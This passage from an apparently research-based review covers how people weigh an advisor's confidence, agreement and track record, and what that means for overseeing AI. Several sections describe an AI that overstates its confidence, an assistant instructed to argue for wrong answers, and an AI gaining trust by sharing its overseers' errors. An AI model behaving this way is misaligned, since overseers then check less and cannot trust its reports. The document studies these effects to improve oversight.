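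The evidence that people punish unfounded confidence is much stronger than the evidence that they punish unfounded doubt. In the second experiment, the unconfident witness was also poorly calibrated, having been right while sounding unsure, but lost no credibility for it. Tenney's 2011 dissertation, *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*, tested whether people simply like modesty and found that observers in an interview setting valued self-knowledge as well as modesty. Sah and colleagues caution that in similar published experiments, the modest people had also made some confident errors.

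Unfounded confidence can go unpenalized when it isn't expressed as a claim that people can check. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had 444 people choose between two possible partners for a task with a prize. Some read a statement from each candidate, and the confident one claimed to have outperformed the vast majority of people on a practice round. Others watched videos in which the confident candidate never mentioned the practice round but had an expansive posture and a confident voice. Before learning how the candidates had done, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident one. After they learned that both candidates had performed below average, the confident candidate's share fell to 40% among the readers but only to 67% among the viewers.

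A smaller experiment with 201 people and a different task gave nearly the same result. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, since a posture doesn't commit anyone to a particular claim. Consistent with this, nonverbal confidence did backfire when it was clearly tied to a claim that could prove false. In AI output, a fluent and authoritative style might work the way posture does. An assured tone is much harder to hold against the AI afterwards than a figure like "95%", which someone can check against results. These experiments did not involve AI, so this is only a conjecture.

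### When people can't see whether the advisor was right

In the study by Tenney and colleagues, participants found out about the witnesses' errors without having to look for them. Sah and colleagues ran two experiments to test what happens when such information is harder to get.

In Study 1, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of 10 people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They divided 100% of their confidence among 14 ten-pound intervals, from 90 to 230 pounds. They then saw an advisor's favoured interval and confidence, and could revise their guess. The advisors were fictional, but participants believed the advisors had seen full-body pictures. More accurate guesses earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

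Each participant had one of four advisors. Confident advisors averaged 95% and unconfident ones 30%, and within each group some advisors were right on all of the first five photographs and others wrong on all five, by 20 to 40 pounds. After each of these photographs, participants learned the true weight. On the last five, every advisor was right, but participants saw neither confidence nor true weights. At the end they rated their advisor's credibility on a scale from 1 to 5:

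| | Confident (95%) | Unconfident (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first five | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong on the first five | 2.23 | 2.84 |

According to the calibration hypothesis, advisors are credible if they are confident only when they have good reason to be, and overconfidence backfires once people discover it. As the hypothesis predicts, confidence raised an accurate advisor's credibility and lowered an inaccurate one's.

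The advisor's confidence, however, made no significant difference to how far people moved their guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.84 with advisors who had been right and 0.54 with those who had been wrong. Since all the advice on the last five photographs was correct, the participants whose advisors had been wrong were now giving good advice too little weight. Seeing errors had made them more suspicious in general. In signal-detection terms, their threshold for rejecting advice had shifted, but they had not become better at telling right advice from wrong.

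Study 2 used five photographs and 377 people, with the same four kinds of advisor. For 120 people, feedback on the advisor's accuracy was free, and another 131 got none. The remaining 126 could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket, when a perfect guess earned only two. The weights of advice were:

| Feedback | Confident advisors | Unconfident advisors | Effect of the advisor's accuracy |
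|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) | 0.82 if right, 0.53 if wrong |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 if right, 0.79 if wrong (not significant) |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | Not significant |

With free feedback, people followed accuracy, much as in Study 1. Without it, they followed confidence and gave right and wrong advice about the same weight. If someone's first guess was correct and the advisor was wrong by 30 pounds, their final estimate would be off by about 28 pounds at a weight of 0.93, and by 18 pounds at 0.60. In this condition too, confidence changed how readily people accepted advice, but it couldn't help them see which advice was wrong because Sah and colleagues had made confidence unrelated to accuracy.

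These participants had good reason to trust the advisor, because they knew it had seen a better picture. Moving nearly all the way to its view would have been right if the 95% had been calibrated, and they had no way to discover that it wasn't.

Participants rated a confident and accurate advisor as less credible when they couldn't see the advisor's accuracy (3.54) than when they could (4.41). Yet the weight of advice was nearly the same, at 0.89 with no feedback and 0.84 with free feedback. Asking overseers how much they trust a confident AI could therefore understate how much the AI influences them.

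### A shortcut or a presumption?

One explanation of these results is the confidence heuristic, which holds that confidence impresses people without much thought, whether or not they have information about accuracy. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun instead propose a "presumption of calibration", in which people assume that confidence is a valid sign of being right until they get evidence about how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy.

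Both accounts make the same prediction when there is no feedback, so the difference between 0.93 and 0.60 in Study 2 can't show which is right. Their predictions differ once people see errors. The heuristic implies that a confident advisor should keep an advantage, while the presumption implies that a confident advisor who is often wrong should lose it. The credibility results from the witness experiments and both of Sah and colleagues' studies favour the presumption. The weights of advice fit it less well, because with free feedback people followed whichever advisors had been right, and calibration itself had no detectable additional effect.

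Price and Stone's results are hard to reconcile with the presumption account, because their students saw how the stocks turned out and still preferred the overconfident advisor. Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons. The students made no predictions of their own and apparently earned nothing for accuracy, so they may not have paid close attention. The stock-by-stock comparison made the overconfident advisor look better. And the two advisors' confidence differed by only about 15 percentage points, compared with 65 in the weight-guessing studies, so the overconfidence may have been too slight to notice. If that last suggestion is right, a moderately overconfident AI could be more dangerous to an overseer than a wildly overconfident one, because its confidence would sway the overseer without seeming excessive.

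Across the four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011), adults and children aged 5 and 6 used informants' confidence and accuracy to judge their credibility. Only the adults also used calibration, or how well an informant's confidence matched their accuracy, and they became worse at using it when they had to do a second task at the same time. This suggests that confidence is easy to use, while calibration takes effort because it requires remembering both how sure someone was and whether they were right.

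The presumption account better describes how attentive people behave when the evidence is clear. People who are distracted, or who find evidence hard to get, behave more as the heuristic predicts. An overseer who must review hundreds of verdicts and seldom learns the right answers is closer to the second group. This does not settle whether a long run of feedback would change the overseer's behavior.

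### How confidence reduces checking

When people could buy feedback, they bought it less often if their advisor was confident. Those with an unconfident advisor bought it an average of 1.58 times out of a possible five, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident one. With unconfident advisors, 53% of people bought it at least once, compared with 35% with confident advisors. Whether the advisor was right did not affect how often people bought feedback. Confident advisors influenced people more, so people had more to lose if those advisors were unreliable, yet they checked up on them less.

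Participants who never paid for feedback gave confident advisors a weight of 0.83 and unconfident ones 0.42. Those who did pay weighted the two almost equally, at 0.67 and 0.68. Sah and colleagues caution that participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the difference may not mean that checking makes people less swayed by confidence. People who are less impressed by confidence may also be more curious about accuracy.

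The feedback people could buy arrived after their final guess, so it could help only with later photographs. An overseer who checks an AI's answer, such as a rater who looks up when a bridge opened, can still reject that answer. The experiment therefore shows that people monitor a confident advisor less, but it is only indirect evidence that they would verify fewer of an AI's individual answers.

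Checking confident answers less often is sensible if the confidence is calibrated. But if answers marked "95%" are right only 70% of the time, an overseer who skips 100 of them misses 30 errors instead of 5, and won't find out without checking some. A small sample would often reveal the problem. An overseer who checked ten of the "95%" answers at random would find at least one error about 97% of the time with the overconfident AI and about 40% of the time with a calibrated one. They would find three or more errors about 62% of the time with the overconfident AI and about 1% of the time with the calibrated one.

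## Do overseers learn from an advisor's track record?

Overseers can compare an AI's stated confidence with its results only if they learn the right answers. Otherwise they must judge the AI by other signs, some of which make an AI look better when it makes the same mistakes they do.

### How a reputation forms when outcomes are known

In a common model of learning, a person who sees an outcome moves their estimate of the advisor's accuracy part of the way towards it. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, use this version in simulations:

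new trust = old trust + α(F − old trust)

Here F is 1 if the advisor was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate, which they set at 0.1. If trust is 0.8, a right answer raises it to 0.82 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.72. The fall is four times the rise, but the update isn't biased, because an advisor that is right 80% of the time produces four rises for every fall, which keeps trust near 0.8.

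In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an advisor's reputation quickly and revise it asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Suppose a person's learning rate is 0.2 for errors and 0.1 for right answers. Their trust in an advisor who is right 80% of the time will then settle around 0.67, and more experience won't close the gap.

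There is some evidence of this asymmetry with machines. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Yu and colleagues in which a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did. It also cites Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), who found that an AI's stated confidence raised people's trust, but less than its accuracy did, whether people read about that accuracy or observed it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the same study as showing that stated confidence changed what people believed about an answer, while observed accuracy had more effect on whether they accepted it.

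Feedback can also raise trust in an advisor without improving decisions much. Ahn and colleagues had 1,511 people predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Some participants learned what each couple had decided. This feedback increased the weight they gave the AI's advice more reliably than explanations of its reasoning did, but it improved their predictions only modestly. Participants who got feedback sometimes moved their estimates past the AI's estimate and sometimes away from it. They often moved away after following the AI on an earlier couple and finding that their own first guess had been better.

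### What a few confident errors cost

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tracked trust over 60 rounds of a betting game. In each round, players saw a question on an invented subject, which they couldn't look up, and a simulated AI's answer with its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned whether it was. In normal rounds the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. One group saw ten normal rounds, then five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal rounds.

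The five confident errors lowered bets by about 1.4 cents. Players in this group bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% for players who saw only normal rounds. Five right answers with low confidence did less damage to trust. Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, last 20 rounds | Correct judgments, last 20 rounds | Earnings from round 19 |
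|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

Bets were still low more than 20 rounds after the last error. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but players were betting on their own judgment of whether the AI was right or wrong. A low bet shows that a player was unsure of that judgment, and such a player might still accept the AI's answer.

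Slow recovery is partly reasonable. In the group that saw five confident errors, only about a third of the AI's answers with over 70% confidence had been right by round 15. Every such answer after that was right, but by round 60 the overall share of correct answers at that confidence level was still about 74%. A player would have had to disregard the early rounds to see that the AI had changed.

Distrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors were all in one subject, either mathematics or trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other.

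### Agreement in place of accuracy

Few overseers find out the right answer after every decision. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people without feedback judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them. If two people answer two-choice questions independently, with accuracies a and b, they agree on this share of them:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54%. The advisors differ by 20 percentage points in accuracy but by only 8 in how often the judge agrees with them.

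People can do better by also using their own confidence, since an advisor who contradicts an answer they are sure of is probably wrong. In Pescetelli and Yeung's model, a judge who is confident to degree p gives the advisor a credit of p for agreeing and 1 − p for disagreeing. Trust is the average credit so far:

trust after n answers = (credit 1 + credit 2 + … + credit n) / n

Suppose a rater judges five sentences and gets two wrong. Advisor A makes the same two mistakes and one of its own, so it gets two right. Advisor B gets all five right.

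| Rater's confidence | Rater's answer | Credit to A | Trust in A | Credit to B | Trust in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | 0.90 (agrees) | 0.90 | 0.90 (agrees) | 0.90 |
| 90% | Wrong | 0.90 (agrees) | 0.90 | 0.10 (disagrees) | 0.50 |
| 60% | Right | 0.40 (disagrees) | 0.73 | 0.60 (agrees) | 0.53 |
| 80% | Wrong | 0.80 (agrees) | 0.75 | 0.20 (disagrees) | 0.45 |
| 70% | Right | 0.70 (agrees) | 0.74 | 0.70 (agrees) | 0.50 |

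The rater ends up trusting A at 0.74 and B at 0.50, although A was right 40% of the time and B 100%. This happens because the rater was confident in the two wrong answers. If the rater had been only 50% sure of those, trust in B would have been slightly higher than trust in A, at 0.64 against 0.60.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea in three experiments with about 50 people each. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which held more, heard a virtual advisor's opinion, and then gave a final answer. The task was hard enough that they were right only about 70% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone after each wrong final answer, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

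When the advisors' judgments were independent of the participants', people without feedback were still influenced more by advisors who were right 80% of the time than by those who were right 60% of the time, and more by calibrated advisors than by uncalibrated ones. The experiment found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, though 23 people per group may have been too few to detect a modest one.

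The second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. One advisor was right 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time, including on 83% of their mistakes. Participants without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisors that agreed with them more often, and accuracy did not affect the ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how far they changed their answers, but agreement had a larger effect. Even participants with feedback trusted an agreeing advisor more than an equally accurate one that agreed less.

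In the third experiment, all three advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but one tended to agree when participants were already confident. Participants trusted that advisor most without feedback and least with it. The results only partly fit the model, which predicted the least trust in an advisor who agreed mainly when participants were unsure. Participants instead trusted that advisor slightly more than a neutral one.

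Ahn and colleagues cite a study by Lu and Yin in which people who had little feedback on an AI model's performance also judged it by how often it agreed with them. This is a problem for oversight because overseers are least likely to notice the errors they would have made themselves, and an AI that makes those errors gains their trust.

Letting people choose their advisors could make this worse. In some of Pescetelli and Yeung's simulations, agents consulted those they trusted most, and groups with opposite biases grew more extreme when feedback was rare. Real people may be less selective. Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice* reviews research on how people choose information sources and finds moderate evidence that they seek sources likely to agree with them, but poor evidence that they avoid sources likely to disagree. Most of that research used political media, where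 people have motives besides accuracy, so Jaquiery studied the question with the dots task, in which participants got to know two advisors and then chose between them. The 50 participants received no feedback while getting to know the advisors, but their answers improved by about 3 percentage points with an 80% accurate advisor and not at all with a 60% accurate one. So they could use good advice without being told it was good, at least when the better advisor also agreed with them more.

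### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test with AI, in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations it was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's answer.

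The table gives the share of people who switched to the advisor's answer on that final question. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a statement of the answer instead of having a conversation. In Experiment 4, some talked to another participant instead of an AI.

| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
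| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people), conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, bare answer | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, bare answer | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 (386 people), AI advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When people received feedback, a perfect record raised an advisor's odds of persuading them about 15-fold over an always-wrong record in Experiment 1, and about 12-fold in the conversations of Experiment 3. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no significant difference. The no-feedback estimate from Experiment 3 is imprecise, but it suggests that a perfect record raised the odds by no more than about 60%. Experiment 3 provides the better comparison between feedback and no feedback because it randomly assigned people to one or the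 other, while Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times.

Only feedback restored learning, and it didn't always restore enough. After seeing four errors in a row, 61% of people in Experiment 1 still let the assistant change their answer to a question they were unsure about. Persuasion stopped being significantly above chance only when people had feedback and were confident in their own correct answer.

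People without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, participants went with the always-right assistant's answer in 83% of disagreements and the always-wrong assistant's in 53%. They also said afterwards that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes. But this awareness did not affect what they did on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough of an answer to keep it, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

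Pescetelli and Yeung's model predicts these results, although their own participants learned without feedback. Jones and colleagues chose four questions that each participant had answered with high confidence, two correctly and two wrongly. The always-right and always-wrong assistants therefore each agreed with two of the participant's answers and disagreed with two. If the participant was equally confident in all four, the model gives each assistant a trust of exactly 0.5. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have kept participants from learning from agreement. An overseer who is usually right when confident would learn more from agreement, but these participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

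The experiments also complicate the idea that trust is easier to lose than to gain. In Experiment 4, the AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation. After four right answers it won 90%, which was not significantly higher. A later comparison that allowed for how often the AI was arguing for the truth did find a rise, from 74% to 90%. In both comparisons, people started out trusting the AI, so their trust had more room to fall after errors than to rise after successes.

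The setting was artificial in ways that matter for oversight, since participants earned nothing for accuracy, most were students at one university, and the assistant was trying to persuade them. Participants who saw only an answer were much harder to persuade, and a rater who sees only a verdict is more like them.

### Does lost trust help people find errors?

In Experiment 3's conversations with feedback, 79% of people rejected the always-wrong assistant's final claim, compared with 33% for the always-right one. The final claim was false for everyone, so the higher rejection rate may not reflect better error detection. A person who had decided to reject whatever the assistant said would also have rejected that claim.

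Experiment 1 is more informative because the final claim was true for about half the participants. People who had seen four errors were harder to persuade, but they were no better at telling true claims from false ones. When judged by changes in confidence, true claims did worse relative to false ones after a bad record than after a good one. This comparison involved only 76 people, and rejecting everything is a sensible response to an advisor that has never been right. Still, the result suggests that a bad record makes people less willing to accept advice rather than better at judging it.

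The betting game results fit the same explanation. A player who accepted every answer with more than 45% confidence would have judged about 91% of normal rounds correctly, close to the 92% achieved by players who saw no confident errors. A more cautious player who accepted only answers above 55% would have caught every wrong answer but rejected a quarter of the right ones, scoring about 83%, close to the 84% that players achieved after nine confident errors. Caution alone could therefore explain the drop in accuracy, but players may also have become worse at reading the AI's confidence, and overall accuracy can't rule that out.

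Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment has the best evidence that an advisor's track record can help people tell good advice from bad. Its calibrated advisors were always right when they said "I'm sure". Among people who received feedback, saying "I'm sure" instead of "I think" increased a calibrated advisor's influence more than an uncalibrated one's. These people had learned when to listen to an advisor, which is more useful than learning how much to trust it overall. The group was small, and the same pattern among people without feedback was not statistically significant.

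### What a usable record needs

An employer that scores an AI by whether overseers accepted its answers repeats the agreement mistake on a larger scale. Advisor A in the example above would score 80% and advisor B 60%. To measure accuracy, the employer needs correct answers from a source independent of both the overseer and the AI. It should also check a random sample of the AI's answers, because checking only suspicious ones misses the errors that nobody suspected. Overseers may not collect such a sample on their own. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, people bought less feedback about confident advisors.

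The record must also contain enough errors to estimate an error rate. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time will give four right answers in a row 81% of the time, so a few outcomes are weak evidence of its error rate. Even 30 checked answers without an error are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. When errors are rare, the standard error of the estimated rate is roughly the rate divided by the square root of the number of errors found. Getting the standard error down to about 20% of the rate takes 25 errors, or about 500 checked answers for an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. An overseer who relies on memory instead, and learns by Pescetelli and Yeung's rule with a learning rate of 0.1, has an estimate about as precise as an average of 19 outcomes, which is too few to tell 95% accuracy from 90%.

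Overseers can use an advisor's overall error rate to decide how suspicious to be, but not to decide which answers to check. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 verdicts, with 18 errors among 900 about places and 32 among 100 about dates. The overall error rate is 5%, but an overseer who knows the breakdown can look up every date and find 32 of the 50 errors by checking a tenth of the verdicts. A breakdown by confidence level would show whether answers marked "95%" are right 95% of the time or only 70%. However, overseers need to find enough errors in each category to estimate its error rate, so a fine breakdown requires far more checking.

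Overseers need to start a new record when the model changes. Suppose the old version was right on 950 of 1,000 checked answers, and its replacement is right only 85% of the time. After 100 more checks, the combined record would still show about 94% accuracy, while a separate record for the new version would show about 15 errors.

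## Does showing an AI's confidence score help people reject its wrong answers?

An AI's track record shows overseers how often it is wrong, but not which answers are wrong. A confidence score on each answer might help with that. Suppose an AI marks 800 answers "95%" and 200 answers "60%". Both figures are calibrated, so 40 of the high-confidence answers and 80 of the low-confidence answers are wrong. Without the scores, overseers catch 35% of the errors in each group. With the scores, they check the low-confidence answers more carefully and accept most of the others with little checking, so they catch 60% of the low-confidence errors and 10% of the high-confidence ones.

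| | Errors | Caught without scores | Caught with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers marked 95% | 40 | 14 | 4 |
| Answers marked 60% | 80 | 28 | 48 |
| All answers | 120 | 42 | 52 |

When overseers see confidence scores, they catch 20 more of the AI's unsure errors but 10 fewer of its confident ones. They catch 10 more errors in total, but the number of confident errors they miss rises from 26 to 36. Showing scores therefore does more harm than good if a confident error does more than twice as much damage as an unsure one. That could easily happen if the people who use the answers later also see "95%" and don't check.

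Overseers who catch fewer confident errors when they see scores aren't necessarily careless, because an ideal overseer would do the same. For example, an overseer with a d′ of 1.09, like the invented rater in the first section, might consider a missed error four times as bad as a wrongly rejected right answer. Without scores, this overseer does best with a threshold that catches about half the errors. With scores, the overseer does best with thresholds that catch 93% of the low-confidence errors but only 19% of the confident ones. In total, the overseer would catch about 82 errors instead of 60, and wrongly reject 95 right answers instead of 119.

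But slightly overconfident scores can eliminate this benefit. If answers marked "95%" are right only 90% of the time, they contain 80 errors instead of 40. At the catch rates in the table, overseers would catch 56 errors with or without the scores. If those answers are right 85% of the time, overseers would catch 60 errors with the scores and 70 without.

### Confidence shown and confidence hidden

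*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment that later studies often cite. In it, 72 online workers predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, saw information about the AI's prediction, and then chose which of the two to submit. Half saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers checked that these figures were well calibrated and drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%.

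Without scores, participants switched to the AI about equally often at every confidence level. With scores, they switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. This held even for participants who had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it. Participants therefore used the scores in the right direction, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

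Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing where the people and the AI went wrong. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and the AI was more accurate at every confidence level. When the AI was confident, people rarely disagreed with it, so trusting it more could change few of their decisions. When it was unsure, people also found the case hard, and their own answers were no better than the AI's.

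On a two-choice question, a calibrated score alone never justifies rejecting an answer, because an AI that picks the likelier option is at least 50% confident in it. But overseers can use the score to judge how much contrary evidence they need. Under the log-odds rule described earlier, an overseer who is 65% sure of the opposite answer should override an AI that is 60% sure, but not one that is 80% sure. Overriding the AI in this way requires evidence it doesn't have, and these participants had little. Some knew the person's marital status when the AI did not, but this made no significant difference to how often they relied on the AI.

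The experiment is a limited test of error-catching because, with 36 people in each half, it could have missed a modest effect on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also analyse the AI's right and wrong predictions together, so participants might have caught more of the low-confidence errors and fewer of the high-confidence ones, as in the invented example, with no visible change in the total.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones for 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people considerably more accurate on the 46 questions but produced no meaningful gain on the 76, where people adopted wrong AI answers more often than not. Low confidence identified questions that needed a human, but people still couldn't reliably find the errors.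 The example's 60% catch rate may be optimistic for questions that people also find hard.

Whether scores help may also depend on how good the AI is. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 online workers sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. They chose a category, saw the AI's advice, chose again, and learned the right answer. Some saw only the AI's top category, always in the same shade of green. Others saw the AI's confidence in all 16 categories, with darker green for higher confidence. Each participant worked with one of three AIs for 192 photographs.

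| AI's accuracy | Effect of showing confidence on odds of a correct final answer | Effect on odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the average person's | −23% | +56% |
| About the same | No significant effect | +41% |
| Above the average person's | +14% | −30% |

The effects on accuracy were small. If 75% of final answers would have been right without the confidence display, these changes in the odds would lower that to 70% with the worst AI and raise it to 77% with the best. But seeing the worst AI's confidence made people more willing to abandon their first answer, when a warning should have made them less willing, even though they received feedback on every photograph.

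Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that calibration was responsible, because the worst AI was also the worst calibrated, but their design can't separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. The display may also have mattered. People who saw confidence also saw the AI's second and third choices, and several green categories might prompt someone to reconsider when a single one wouldn't. With the best AI, people kept their own answers more often and did better. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that its confidence helped people see when they could safely rely on themselves.

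### When the label is right and when it misleads

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, examined how people respond to individual items when the AI's confidence does or doesn't match whether its answer is correct. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw it again with an AI's answer and a phrase meaning that the system was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could change their answer. The AI was a script that answered ten of the puzzles correctly. In a pilot study, people working alone solved only about 26% of the puzzles.

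The researchers call a puzzle "calibrated" if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The other five puzzles were labeled as moderate confidence.

| | "Calibrated" (8 puzzles) | "Miscalibrated" (7 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
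| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Both bias figures are odds ratios. Automation bias covers people who started out right and then saw a wrong answer from the AI. A value of 1 would mean they were as likely to switch to the wrong answer as to keep their own, and a lower value means they kept their own more often. Conservatism bias covers people who started out wrong and then saw the right answer from the AI. A value above 1 means they rejected the correction more often than they accepted it.

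High confidence made wrong answers more persuasive, but most people who had solved a puzzle still kept their solution. Low confidence did more harm, because people usually rejected the AI's right answers when it was only "slightly" confident.

Fregosi and colleagues apply "calibrated" to individual answers, although calibration usually describes many answers together. They were in effect testing discrimination, or whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with ideal labels on eight puzzles and inverted labels on seven. People followed the labels even though, taken together, they gave almost no information about which answers were right.

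The definition also means that the two columns compare confidence labels. A wrong answer counted as calibrated only if its label was low, so the automation-bias figures are 0.14 for wrong answers with low labels and 0.46 for wrong answers with high ones. The conservatism figures compare right answers with high labels to right answers with low ones. Someone who accepted more advice when the label was high, without noticing whether the label fitted the answer, would produce the same pattern in both rows. The 20-point gain shows what people can achieve when the AI's confidence happens to be right, but they had no way of knowing when it was.

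Every participant saw confidence labels, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding them. Even without labels, an AI that is right on half the puzzles would probably help people who solve a quarter of them. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty or learning may have affected the results.

Participants also rated how useful the advice was on each puzzle, from 1 to 4. Ratings averaged 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low confidence, with a smaller gap between calibrated items (2.21) and miscalibrated ones (2.09). An employer who chose between AI systems by asking overseers which was more useful might end up with the one that sounds more confident.

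### What a score that is ten points too high does

Real AI systems are more likely to overstate their confidence than to invert it. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of overstated and understated confidence by asking people to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People were right 65% of the time without help. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

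Each of the two experiments had 126 participants, who worked through ten practice photographs and then 30 more without feedback. In the first experiment, participants got no help judging the AI's confidence. In the second, the researchers told them before the practice round whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, explained what that meant, and gave feedback on each practice answer and on overall accuracy.

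In the table, "misuse" means relying on the AI when it is wrong, and "disuse" means not relying on it when it is right. Neither rate has the same denominator as the adoption rate, so they are better for comparing groups than for estimating how many errors people accepted.

| Stated confidence | Told about calibration | Adoption | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
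| 70% | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, adoption of the AI's advice rose by 13 to 17 percentage points for every extra ten points of stated confidence, although the AI's accuracy never changed. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. Most people in both groups thought the AI's confidence was about right.

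After the warning, about three quarters of each group identified the miscalibration. Misuse of the overconfident AI fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. Participants came to trust the AI's answers less, as well as its confidence, and adopted its advice less often than people with the well-calibrated AI did. A more sensible response would have been just to subtract about ten points from each confidence score. In signal-detection terms, the warning seems to have raised their threshold for accepting advice without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

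Participants received the warning and the practice feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the distrust. The two experiments also used separate samples, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each. Ten practice photographs, with about three errors among them, are far too few for participants to learn how confidence relates to accuracy.

### Learning to read the scores

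With more feedback, people can learn to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, at least in easy conditions. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots for one second, saw an AI's verdict on which colour had more dots, and judged whether the verdict was right. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. After each of 50 trials, they found out whether they had judged correctly.

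The AI was right half the time. One group saw high confidence scores on right answers and low scores on wrong ones. For other groups, the researchers shifted the scores up or down, or reversed them so that high confidence meant a wrong answer.

| AI's confidence | Judgments correct, first 10 trials | Judgments correct, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
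| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. With the standard AI, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 48% to 18%, while acceptance of right answers rose from 72% to 90%. These averages imply that d′ for the standard AI group rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, while c barely changed. This group got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas people warned about the city photographs just became more suspicious.

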